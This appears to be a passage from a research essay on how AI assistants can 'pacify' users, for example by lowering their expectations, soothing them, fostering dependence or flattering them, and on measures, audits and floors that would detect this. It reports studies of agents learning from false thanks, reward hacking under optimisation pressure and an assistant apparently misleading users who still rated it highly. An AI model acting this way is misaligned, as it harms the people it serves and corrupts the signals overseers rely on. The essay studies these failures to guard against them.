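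For example, suppose the threshold is 80% and the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 95%, 95% and 90%. Their combined probability is about 81%, so the assistant learns to write all three. If the fourth has a probability of 30%, the combined probability drops to 24%, and the assistant learns to leave that piece to the programmer. The method needs no ratings from users, and in this case a language model, rather than people, wrote the example programs.

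Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 programming problems, using language models to simulate the programmer. With one simulated programmer, a small model trained this way led to correct solutions for 17.6% of problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. With another, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%.

They then recruited 18 people, who each worked on one of two problems. Participants spent 25 minutes working without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant used the new method, and the other was the same model without the extra training, limited to short suggestions. Participants did not know which was which.

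| Measure | Trained to empower | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance, but the differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. People accepted a larger share of the new assistant's suggestions, but it made fewer, so they accepted fewer in total (about 17 each, compared with 21).

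The study offers some evidence that users won't dislike an assistant that leaves decisions to them. However, enjoyment and acceptance are signs of satisfaction, and the study didn't test whether people understood their programs better or could do more without help afterwards. It also can't show that the empowerment theory was responsible for the results, since an engineer could arrive at the rule "stop when unsure" without it.

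The principle could go wrong outside programming, because a predictable action can still be important. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could take predictable actions on people's behalf. If a tenant has missed every appeal deadline so far, an assistant could correctly predict that she will miss the next one and so never mention it. Such an assistant would leave fewer decisions to people as they became more passive.

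### Freedom to pursue a life plan

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) argues that the number of options people have matters less than what they can do with them. It builds on the capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum, which defines a person's freedom as the set of lives she could lead, given her resources, her abilities and the society around her. Some of those lives keep her above a minimum level of every basic capability, such as bodily health, relationships with others and control over her surroundings.

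They set two conditions that an AI system must meet to treat her acceptably:

- It must leave her at least one life above all the minimums.
- For each of the lives that are best by her own considered values, it must leave her that life or another she values at least as much.

The first condition gives the tenant little protection, since a system could take away nearly all her acceptable lives and still satisfy it. The second protects her more. If becoming an electrician was among the best lives open to her, the assistant wronged her by encouraging her to drop her training, unless it gave her something she valued as much. But London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed, so their model doesn't settle whether to judge her case by what she valued before the assistant influenced her or by what she values now.

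London and Heidari also distinguish weak benefits from meaningful ones. A voice-controlled speaker lets its owner play music without picking up her phone, but this extra option makes little difference to most people. A benefit is meaningful if it strengthens a basic capability or helps someone pursue a plan she cares about, as a meal-planning system might for an older man who wants to keep living independently. They add that relying on a system for something essential makes its failures dangerous, even if the task looks ordinary.

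Heitzig and Potham object that an AI would need a deep understanding of human life to apply such an account, and that the list of basic capabilities is hard to draw up. London and Heidari offer their model as a shared vocabulary for designers and ethicists to use before building a system, not as something to program into a machine. A city could use it to decide which of its tenants' freedoms an assistant must protect, but would still need a way to measure those freedoms.

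### Deference and harmful choices

People often willingly give up some choices for safety or to save time, so an AI that keeps handing choices back could be a nuisance. In reply, Mitelut and colleagues ask who has the right to hand over most of humanity's decisions, and whether doing so could ever be safe when the technology keeps changing. Those are good questions about a whole society, but they don't address individual cases, such as a tenant who wants an AI to handle forms they hate filling in.

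Heitzig and Potham's measure handles her case better. She can leave the forms to a robot and keep her power, as long as the robot would follow a different instruction if she changed her mind. The robot might still annoy her by offering eight options when she always wants the same one. Heitzig and Potham suggest that, as a compromise, the robot gradually learn what she is likely to want and give those goals more weight. This would make the robot more convenient, but options she had stopped wanting would count for less, and the robot could gain by making her wants easier to satisfy. A designer could limit this by setting a minimum weight for every goal.

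Some options also harm the people who use them. Heitzig and Potham's robot would compare the power a dangerous option gives someone now with the power she would lose if she hurt herself, and would offer the option only if it predicted that she probably wouldn't. It could therefore withhold options from people based on its own forecast, which is a form of paternalism.

London and Heidari set a stricter test. They describe a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards the wrong train, and a friend who pulls him off. The friend is justified because she knows where he wants to go, he has missed a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off a train is a minor imposition compared with taking the wrong journey. An AI system will seldom meet all four conditions, because it can usually tell people what they have missed. London and Heidari are more comfortable with restrictions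 people choose for themselves, such as software someone installs before a night out to stop himself sending emails while drunk.

### One person's power over another

An assistant that increases its user's power can reduce somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager whose scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, so the rest of the team struggles to meet. They studied the problem in simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, for instance by increasing her empowerment, then compared the bystander's influence with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random.

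The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues designed the grids to reveal this problem, and their bystanders couldn't learn to work around the assistant, so the percentages don't predict how often it would happen in an office. But more capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, so designers can reduce the problem by choosing a better objective.

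Heitzig and Potham's population total is one candidate, because it includes the bystander. It also captures part of what Pettit means by domination. When the robot estimates a tenant's chances of reaching her goals, it averages over all the goals her landlord might have, including any that would lead him to evict her. Suppose she could certainly reach any of four goals if he left her alone, but none if he evicted her. If half of his possible goals would lead him to evict her, her chance of reaching each goal is 0.5 and her power is 0 bits instead of 2, even if he is kind to her now.

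In Heitzig and Potham's formula, a landlord's ability to evict his tenant counts towards his power, just as his ability to repair her roof does. The formula's weighting for inequality would often favour the tenant, but only because she has less power, since it doesn't treat control over another person as worse than other kinds of power. Heitzig and Potham leave people's power over one another to future research.

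### Errors in the model and the list of goals

The robot acts on its estimates of what people could do, which may be wrong. If its model overestimates how well tenants understand official letters, it will count an appeal as one of their options even though most of them couldn't manage one. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could even favour such errors, because a robot that overestimates people's power appears to be doing well. Choosing actions less rigidly reduces the damage but doesn't correct the model. The city could check the estimates by asking a random sample of tenants to try to lodge an appeal and counting how many succeed.

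Even with a perfect model, someone would have to list the possible goals, and how they write the list affects the result. Suppose a tenant can choose any of 16 ringtones for the assistant's calls and can also appeal against decisions. If these are listed as 17 separate goals, she has log<sub>2</sub> 17, or 4.09 bits, and abolishing appeals removes only 0.09 bits. If every combination of a ringtone and an appeal or no appeal is listed as a separate goal, she has 5 bits and loses 1. In both cases the ringtones count for far more than the appeal.

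Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can divide some goals more finely than others. As an alternative, they suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But someone still has to decide how finely the model distinguishes between states. London and Heidari's account avoids the error by treating the ringtones as a trivial benefit, but it requires someone to judge what is trivial.

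### Suffering that an option count leaves out

A woman in constant pain who can still work, travel and see her friends may have as much measured power as a woman in good health. Pain lowers her score only if it stops her doing something, or if the list of goals includes being free of pain. Even then, being free of pain would be one goal among many, with no more weight than a trivial goal such as choosing a ringtone.

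Defenders can reply that people with more power are generally better able to relieve their own suffering. That is true of most adults, but not of a care-home resident with advanced dementia, who can do very little whether she is comfortable or frightened. The measure depends on what she can bring about, so it hardly distinguishes her comfort from her fear. London and Heidari's account handles this case better because it draws on Nussbaum's basic capabilities, which include bodily health and emotions.

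Heitzig and Potham also describe using their measure as a limit instead of a target. A system could pursue another aim, such as helping its user or making people comfortable, as long as it didn't predict that its actions would reduce people's long-term power. This limit might have stopped the housing assistant from encouraging tenants to forget their right of appeal. It would do much less for the resident with dementia, who has little power left to protect, so her carers would still need to watch her for signs of pain and fear.

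## Testing the candidate measures against pacification

A measure guards well against pacification if a system can't raise its score by making people expect less, measuring them when they're in a good mood, losing its unhappiest users or making people depend on it. The measure should also detect the opposite failure, in which a system leaves people free but miserable.

In the table, "holds" means the shortcut wouldn't improve the score or, in the last column, that the score would show the misery. "Fails" means the problem would go unnoticed or even earn a reward. "Partly" means the result depends on the details. No published study appears to have applied all seven measures to one system, so these ratings are judgements from the evidence on each measure.

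| Measure | Lowered expectations | Shifted mood | Selective response | Growing dependence | Free but miserable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fails | Holds |
| Life satisfaction | Fails | Partly | Partly | Fails | Holds |
| Session ratings | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly |
| Later regret or endorsement | Partly | Holds | Partly | Partly | Partly |
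| Autonomy scales | Fails | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fails |
| Goal-attainment power | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Complaints and exits | Fails | Partly | Partly | Fails | Partly |

**Lowered expectations.** People rate a session or their lives against what they think possible, so both scores can rise when they expect less. People who want little seldom feel held back, which raises autonomy scores, and people who think nobody owes them anything don't complain. Ratings of how pleasant the current moment is depend less on comparison, though disappointment still affects them. Later endorsement is a reliable test only if people have since learned what they missed. Lowered expectations don't raise the power measure, because it counts goals whether or not a person still wants them.

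**Shifted mood.** A joke can raise a session rating within seconds. It can also raise a mood score, unless researchers ask at random times. The system would then have to cheer people up all day to raise the score, which would be a real benefit. Mood also affects answers about life satisfaction and autonomy, and may delay a complaint. The improved mood will usually have passed by the time of a survey weeks later, and mood isn't part of the calculation of power.

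**Selective response.** Session ratings come only from people who still use the service and choose to answer. Other surveys have the same problem unless researchers draw a random sample at the start and keep following those who leave. A count of exits includes people the surveys miss, but the least confident users may leave without complaining. An estimate of power avoids the problem if it covers former users, because it doesn't depend on survey answers.

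**Growing dependence.** In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an AI model that sought a personal relationship to different degrees. Participants talked with it every weekday for four weeks. At first they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Over the same period, users of the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and became keener to have an AI companion in future. The gap in engagement ratings therefore narrowed as attachment grew, and measures of emotional and social health showed no difference.

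Counting exits doesn't detect dependence, because dependent people stay. Measuring power doesn't detect it either, because the measure includes goals that people can reach only with the system's help. Autonomy scales may detect some dependence, since they include questions about whether people feel they *have* to do things. Some heavy users will also come to regret their use, though others will be glad of it.

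A person can be free but miserable. Measures of mood and life satisfaction detect misery whatever its cause, while ratings, regret and complaints detect it only when people blame the service. Someone who is lonely or in pain can still score high on power, and on autonomy if she acts for her own reasons.

Power and the two wellbeing measures make up for some of each other's weaknesses, but no measure in the table rules out dependence on the system. The most direct test for dependence is to take the system away for a while and see how people manage.

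### The benefits claimant again

In the benefits office example, the claimant's rating is 5 + outcome − expectation. She starts with an outcome of 4 and an expectation of 6. Resolving her claim raises the outcome to 6, while soothing her lowers the expectation to 3.

To work out her power, suppose she has four goals. She can reach three of them in any case, and the fourth is getting the money the office owes her. Left alone, she would have an even chance of winning it on appeal. Once she believes part-payment is normal, she has no chance, because she doesn't know there is anything to appeal.

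| Measure | Left alone | Claim resolved | Expectations lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating when the case closes | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Rating weeks later | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Rating weeks later, once she has seen what the office owed her | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Goal-attainment power | 1.70 bits | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Complaints | Probably one | None | None |

Resolving the claim scores highest only on power and the informed later rating. Asking her for the rating later makes no difference by itself, because she still believes what the assistant told her. A letter showing what the office owed and what it paid brings her expectation back to 6.

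Her mood would probably be better that afternoon if she had the soothing chat, but better once the money arrived if her claim was resolved. Her life satisfaction might rise slightly either way, but too little for anyone to trace it to one claim. An autonomy scale would probably not detect the difference, since she wouldn't feel that anyone had blocked her.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when customers can't check an agent's work. Small AI models worked as customer-service agents, and another model played the customers, who couldn't see the database that held their bookings. Each night the agents learned from conversations that seemed to have satisfied the customers. One customer asked to cancel all their flights and then warmly thanked the agent, which hadn't completed the task.

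About 80% of the conversations that the agents learned from were failures like this. The larger agent completed 23% of its test tasks at the start and 4% after a month. When it learned only from real successes, its score still fell to 13%, so the false thanks may explain only part of the drop. Kongsilp concludes that a user's verdict is worth learning from only when the user could check the result.

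### What complaints and exits reveal

Complaints can't show whether a person's claim was resolved or she was only soothed, because in both cases she no longer wants to complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. An organisation can learn from an exit that something is wrong, but from a complaint it can also learn what is wrong.

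Complaining and leaving can strengthen each other, as in a boycott, where people complain and stop buying at the same time (*Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026)). People who think their complaints count are less likely to leave, according to *Effective Voice* (2020). Few exits may therefore mean that an organisation listens well, or that its members have nowhere else to go. Benefits claimants usually have nowhere else to go, so the benefits office has to learn of its mistakes from complaints.

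A rise in complaints doesn't always mean the service has gotten worse, either. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the protests that followed when OpenAI decided to withdraw GPT-4o. Many users relied on ChatGPT for work or study, and some felt that their AI companion could not exist at another company. They protested because they couldn't take what they valued elsewhere. Their complaints reflected attachment to the old model as well as unhappiness with the company.

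A fall in complaints is just as ambiguous. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 people in one year and 300 of them appeal. The next year, only 150 wrongly refused people appeal. If auditors checking random files find that wrong refusals have fallen to 500, the share who appeal is still 30%, and the service has improved. If they find 1,000 wrong refusals again, the share has halved to 15%, and claimants have become less able or less inclined to object. The auditors should compare cases with similar sums at stake, since people may reasonably let small mistakes go.

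This kind of audit takes skilled staff time. A national audit office or ombudsman should run it so that the benefits office isn't evaluating its own work.

### A floor under people's freedom

Since power and wellbeing measures fail in different cases, a designer could raise wellbeing as far as possible without letting people's freedom fall below a set level. A floor at 1.70 bits, the claimant's power before the assistant acted, would rule out lowering her expectations. Of the two remaining options, resolving the claim gets the higher rating, so the assistant would resolve it. A weighted average of the two scores would protect her less, because a large enough gain in ratings could make up for lost power.

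Heitzig and Potham mention two versions of such a limit for a whole population. One forbids any fall in people's long-term power, and the other forbids a fall below the starting level. They warn that the system may find no action that satisfies the limit. An office whose budget has shrunk, for example, may be unable to keep claimants as powerful as they were last year.

The starting-level version also lets a system take back power it has given. If the assistant raised the claimant to 2 bits, it could later take away 0.30 bits to get better ratings. And this floor does little for someone who starts with almost no power.

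No deployed system seems to have used a floor based on measured power. A floor made of specific rights would be easier to build. Every decision letter could state the sum the office owes and how to appeal, a person could answer the phone, and someone independent could overturn decisions. All of this would take staff time. Legislators or a regulator would have to set the floor, because an office that competes on satisfaction scores has an incentive to set it low.

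### Measures kept out of training

A company can also collect a held-out measure, which it never uses to train the system or choose between versions, so the system isn't rewarded for changing it. The benefits office could tune its assistant for satisfaction while auditors checked each month whether 500 randomly chosen claimants had received the right amount.

Kongsilp found such a check essential in a simulated online shop. A model tried to buy what customers had asked for, judged its own attempts, taking the customers' reactions into account, and learned each night from the attempts it considered successful. On tasks it never learned from, its average score rose from 15 out of 100 to 52 within a week, fell back to 15 by the end of the second week, and was 5 after a year. In shorter runs, 17% to 47% of the attempts that models judged successful and learned from were actually failures.

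*Better Call Reward* (2026), which examines AI models for legal reasoning, suggests two ways to compare a training score with true quality. One is to track the correlation between them. It should stay near 1, and it falls towards 0 or below as the score becomes unreliable. Tracking the correlation could miss the benefits office's problem. If the assistant lowered everyone's expectations by 3, every rating would rise by 3, but people with better outcomes would still give higher ratings, so the correlation wouldn't change.

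The other way is to compare the rise in the score with the rise expected from the change in true quality. Here ratings have risen by 3 and outcomes by 0, so the gap is 3 and the problem is clear.

Held-out measures lose their value if managers reward teams for improving them. amandango's *AI Wellbeing Dashboard* proposes a public ranking of AI products based on users' answers after each conversation, including whether it made them feel more able to make their own choices. Asking about choice as well as mood is better than asking for a thumbs-up. But amandango wants the ranking to put pressure on companies, and that pressure would turn the questions into targets. An outside auditor would need to hold some questions back, and the company would have to accept not using some of its most informative data to improve the product.

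### Groups the system hasn't influenced

An audit can show that ratings no longer match outcomes. To establish that the system caused the mismatch, someone also has to compare its users with a similar group that it hasn't influenced.

Social media companies already withhold a team's new features from some groups of users, typically for 6 to 12 months. Facebook once removed some of its quality filters for a randomly chosen group. According to Cunningham and colleagues, those users were more active than others after a month, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but less active after two years. A one-month test would have led the company to choose the wrong version even by its own standards.

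A comparison group also stops a company from taking credit for things it didn't cause. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, participants rated, on a five-point scale, how much better the advice had made them feel. People who had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher than people who hadn't. The difference was just as large in the comparison group, who had only talked about their hobbies.

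These groups have to be big, because changes to a feed have very little effect on broad wellbeing. A trial needs roughly 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. A large platform can easily run a trial of this size, but a city's benefits office probably can't.

The comparison also weakens over time, because people without the assistant have friends who use it. If the assistant is useful, some people have to go without it for months. Only the operator can assign people at random, so a regulator would have to require the trial and give outside researchers access to the results.

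### Asking people weeks later

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode of their language models that aims at long-term wellbeing. Their example is someone who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about a love interest's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the situation, even though each reply would still get a good rating.

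They suggest asking consenting users days or weeks later about things such as regret and progress towards their goals. Companies would use the answers to evaluate their models first, and to train them only once researchers had shown that the questions worked. The training signals differ in cost:

- The cheapest are signs in a single reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's point of view.
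- A more expensive option is a second model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out.
- The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by how people felt about the results later.

Trials support the case for waiting. Kirk and colleagues conclude that early preferences overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking AI later. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial with 992 people in which changes in how useful and close the AI seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation. A single session could not have shown this. Long follow-ups are also feasible, since Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants. But these people had signed up for a study, and ordinary users would be harder to reach.

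Training a system on regret, as Anderson and colleagues plan to do, is riskier than using regret as a check. A system rewarded when people have few regrets could help them make better decisions, or it could convince them that bad decisions were fine. People also can't regret losses they never learn about, and people whom Claude had apparently misled still gave their conversations above-average ratings.

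The survey should therefore give people the relevant facts first. A benefits office can do that, but nobody can tell a user what would have happened if an assistant hadn't encouraged her to leave her partner.

Follow-ups also require companies to collect sensitive information about people's lives. Anderson and colleagues accept this objection and ask companies to collect as little as possible, and only from volunteers. They reply that engagement targets also have long-term effects on people's lives, which nobody audits.

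### Letting people choose the objective

The same proposal would let users choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. In every role, the assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it or switch roles. Companies would disclose what the assistant optimises for in each role and repeat their tests after major updates.

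This answers the charge of paternalism well, because the user asks for the challenge. The claimant could choose a mode that always tells her if the office may owe her more, even when the news is unwelcome. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and they want audits of those too.

Evidence from social media suggests that few people would make the choice. Most platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that only a few percent of users used any ranking controls other than choosing whom to follow. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making its controls more prominent. Even so, a company that sets the default will choose the objective for most people.

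People's choices also depend on what they have been using. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that flattery narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask an AI for advice and their inclination to ask close friends or family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than with a neutral AI. Someone who chooses a flattering assistant after months of flattery may prefer it because of that exposure. A choice made before heavy use, or after a break, is better evidence of what she values.

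Companies would have to build and test several modes, and regulators would have to check that each worked as labelled. Letting people choose a mode also does not protect their outside options, such as a route of appeal, which a claimant needs even with an excellent coach.

### Limiting how hard a system pushes

Engineers can also make a system optimize a score less strongly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a hypothetical model with three possible replies. The good reply has a true quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, and the mediocre one has a true quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. Each appears 49% of the time. The bad reply has a true quality of 0.4 and appears only 2% of the time, but a flaw in the scoring gives it the highest score, 0.64.

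Suppose the system writes several replies and sends whichever scores highest. The more it writes, the harder it is optimising.

| Replies to choose from | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Choosing from four replies is clearly better than sending the first one. With a hundred, the bad reply nearly always appears and is chosen. The score rises throughout the table, so the engineers need a held-out measure to find out where to stop.

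The robot that Heitzig and Potham describe has an adjustable limit of this kind. When one action scores one bit higher than another, the robot is twice as likely to take the higher-scoring action at a setting of 1, and 32 times as likely at a setting of 5.

Engineers can set limits like these easily, but a company that does so gives up some real improvements and may lose users to rivals that optimize harder. It would also have to limit its product tests, since choosing the best-scoring of many versions is also a form of optimization.

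### Does every measure fail in the end?

A sceptic could say that all these designs only delay the problem, because any proxy will fail under enough pressure. Research on reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted, gives this view considerable support. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the common finding that the gap between score and true quality widens with pressure, whatever the system intends.

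But measures differ in how fast they fail and in whether anyone would notice. Session ratings can fail within one conversation, and the failure is hard to notice because the users' own expectations have changed. Life satisfaction probably fails more slowly, because a single service has little effect on it, but its failure is just as hard to notice.

A right of appeal can fail quickly if an office buries the form on its website, but an inspector who tries to lodge a test appeal will discover this the same day. Audited payments should fail slowly and visibly, since the office would have to falsify records that outsiders can check against payslips. Estimates of power can fail unnoticed if they come only from the system's own model, but auditors can reveal the failure by asking real claimants to try the actions they are supposed to be able to take.

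The measures that fail visibly are those someone can check without relying on the opinions of people the system has influenced. They are therefore the best ones to hold out or use as floors. Satisfaction scores can guide everyday improvements as long as they remain consistent with the audits.

This answers only part of the objection, because even a visible failure won't be corrected unless someone looks for it and has the power to change the target. A pacified public won't demand such oversight, so legislators would need to set the auditor's powers and budget before the system goes into service.
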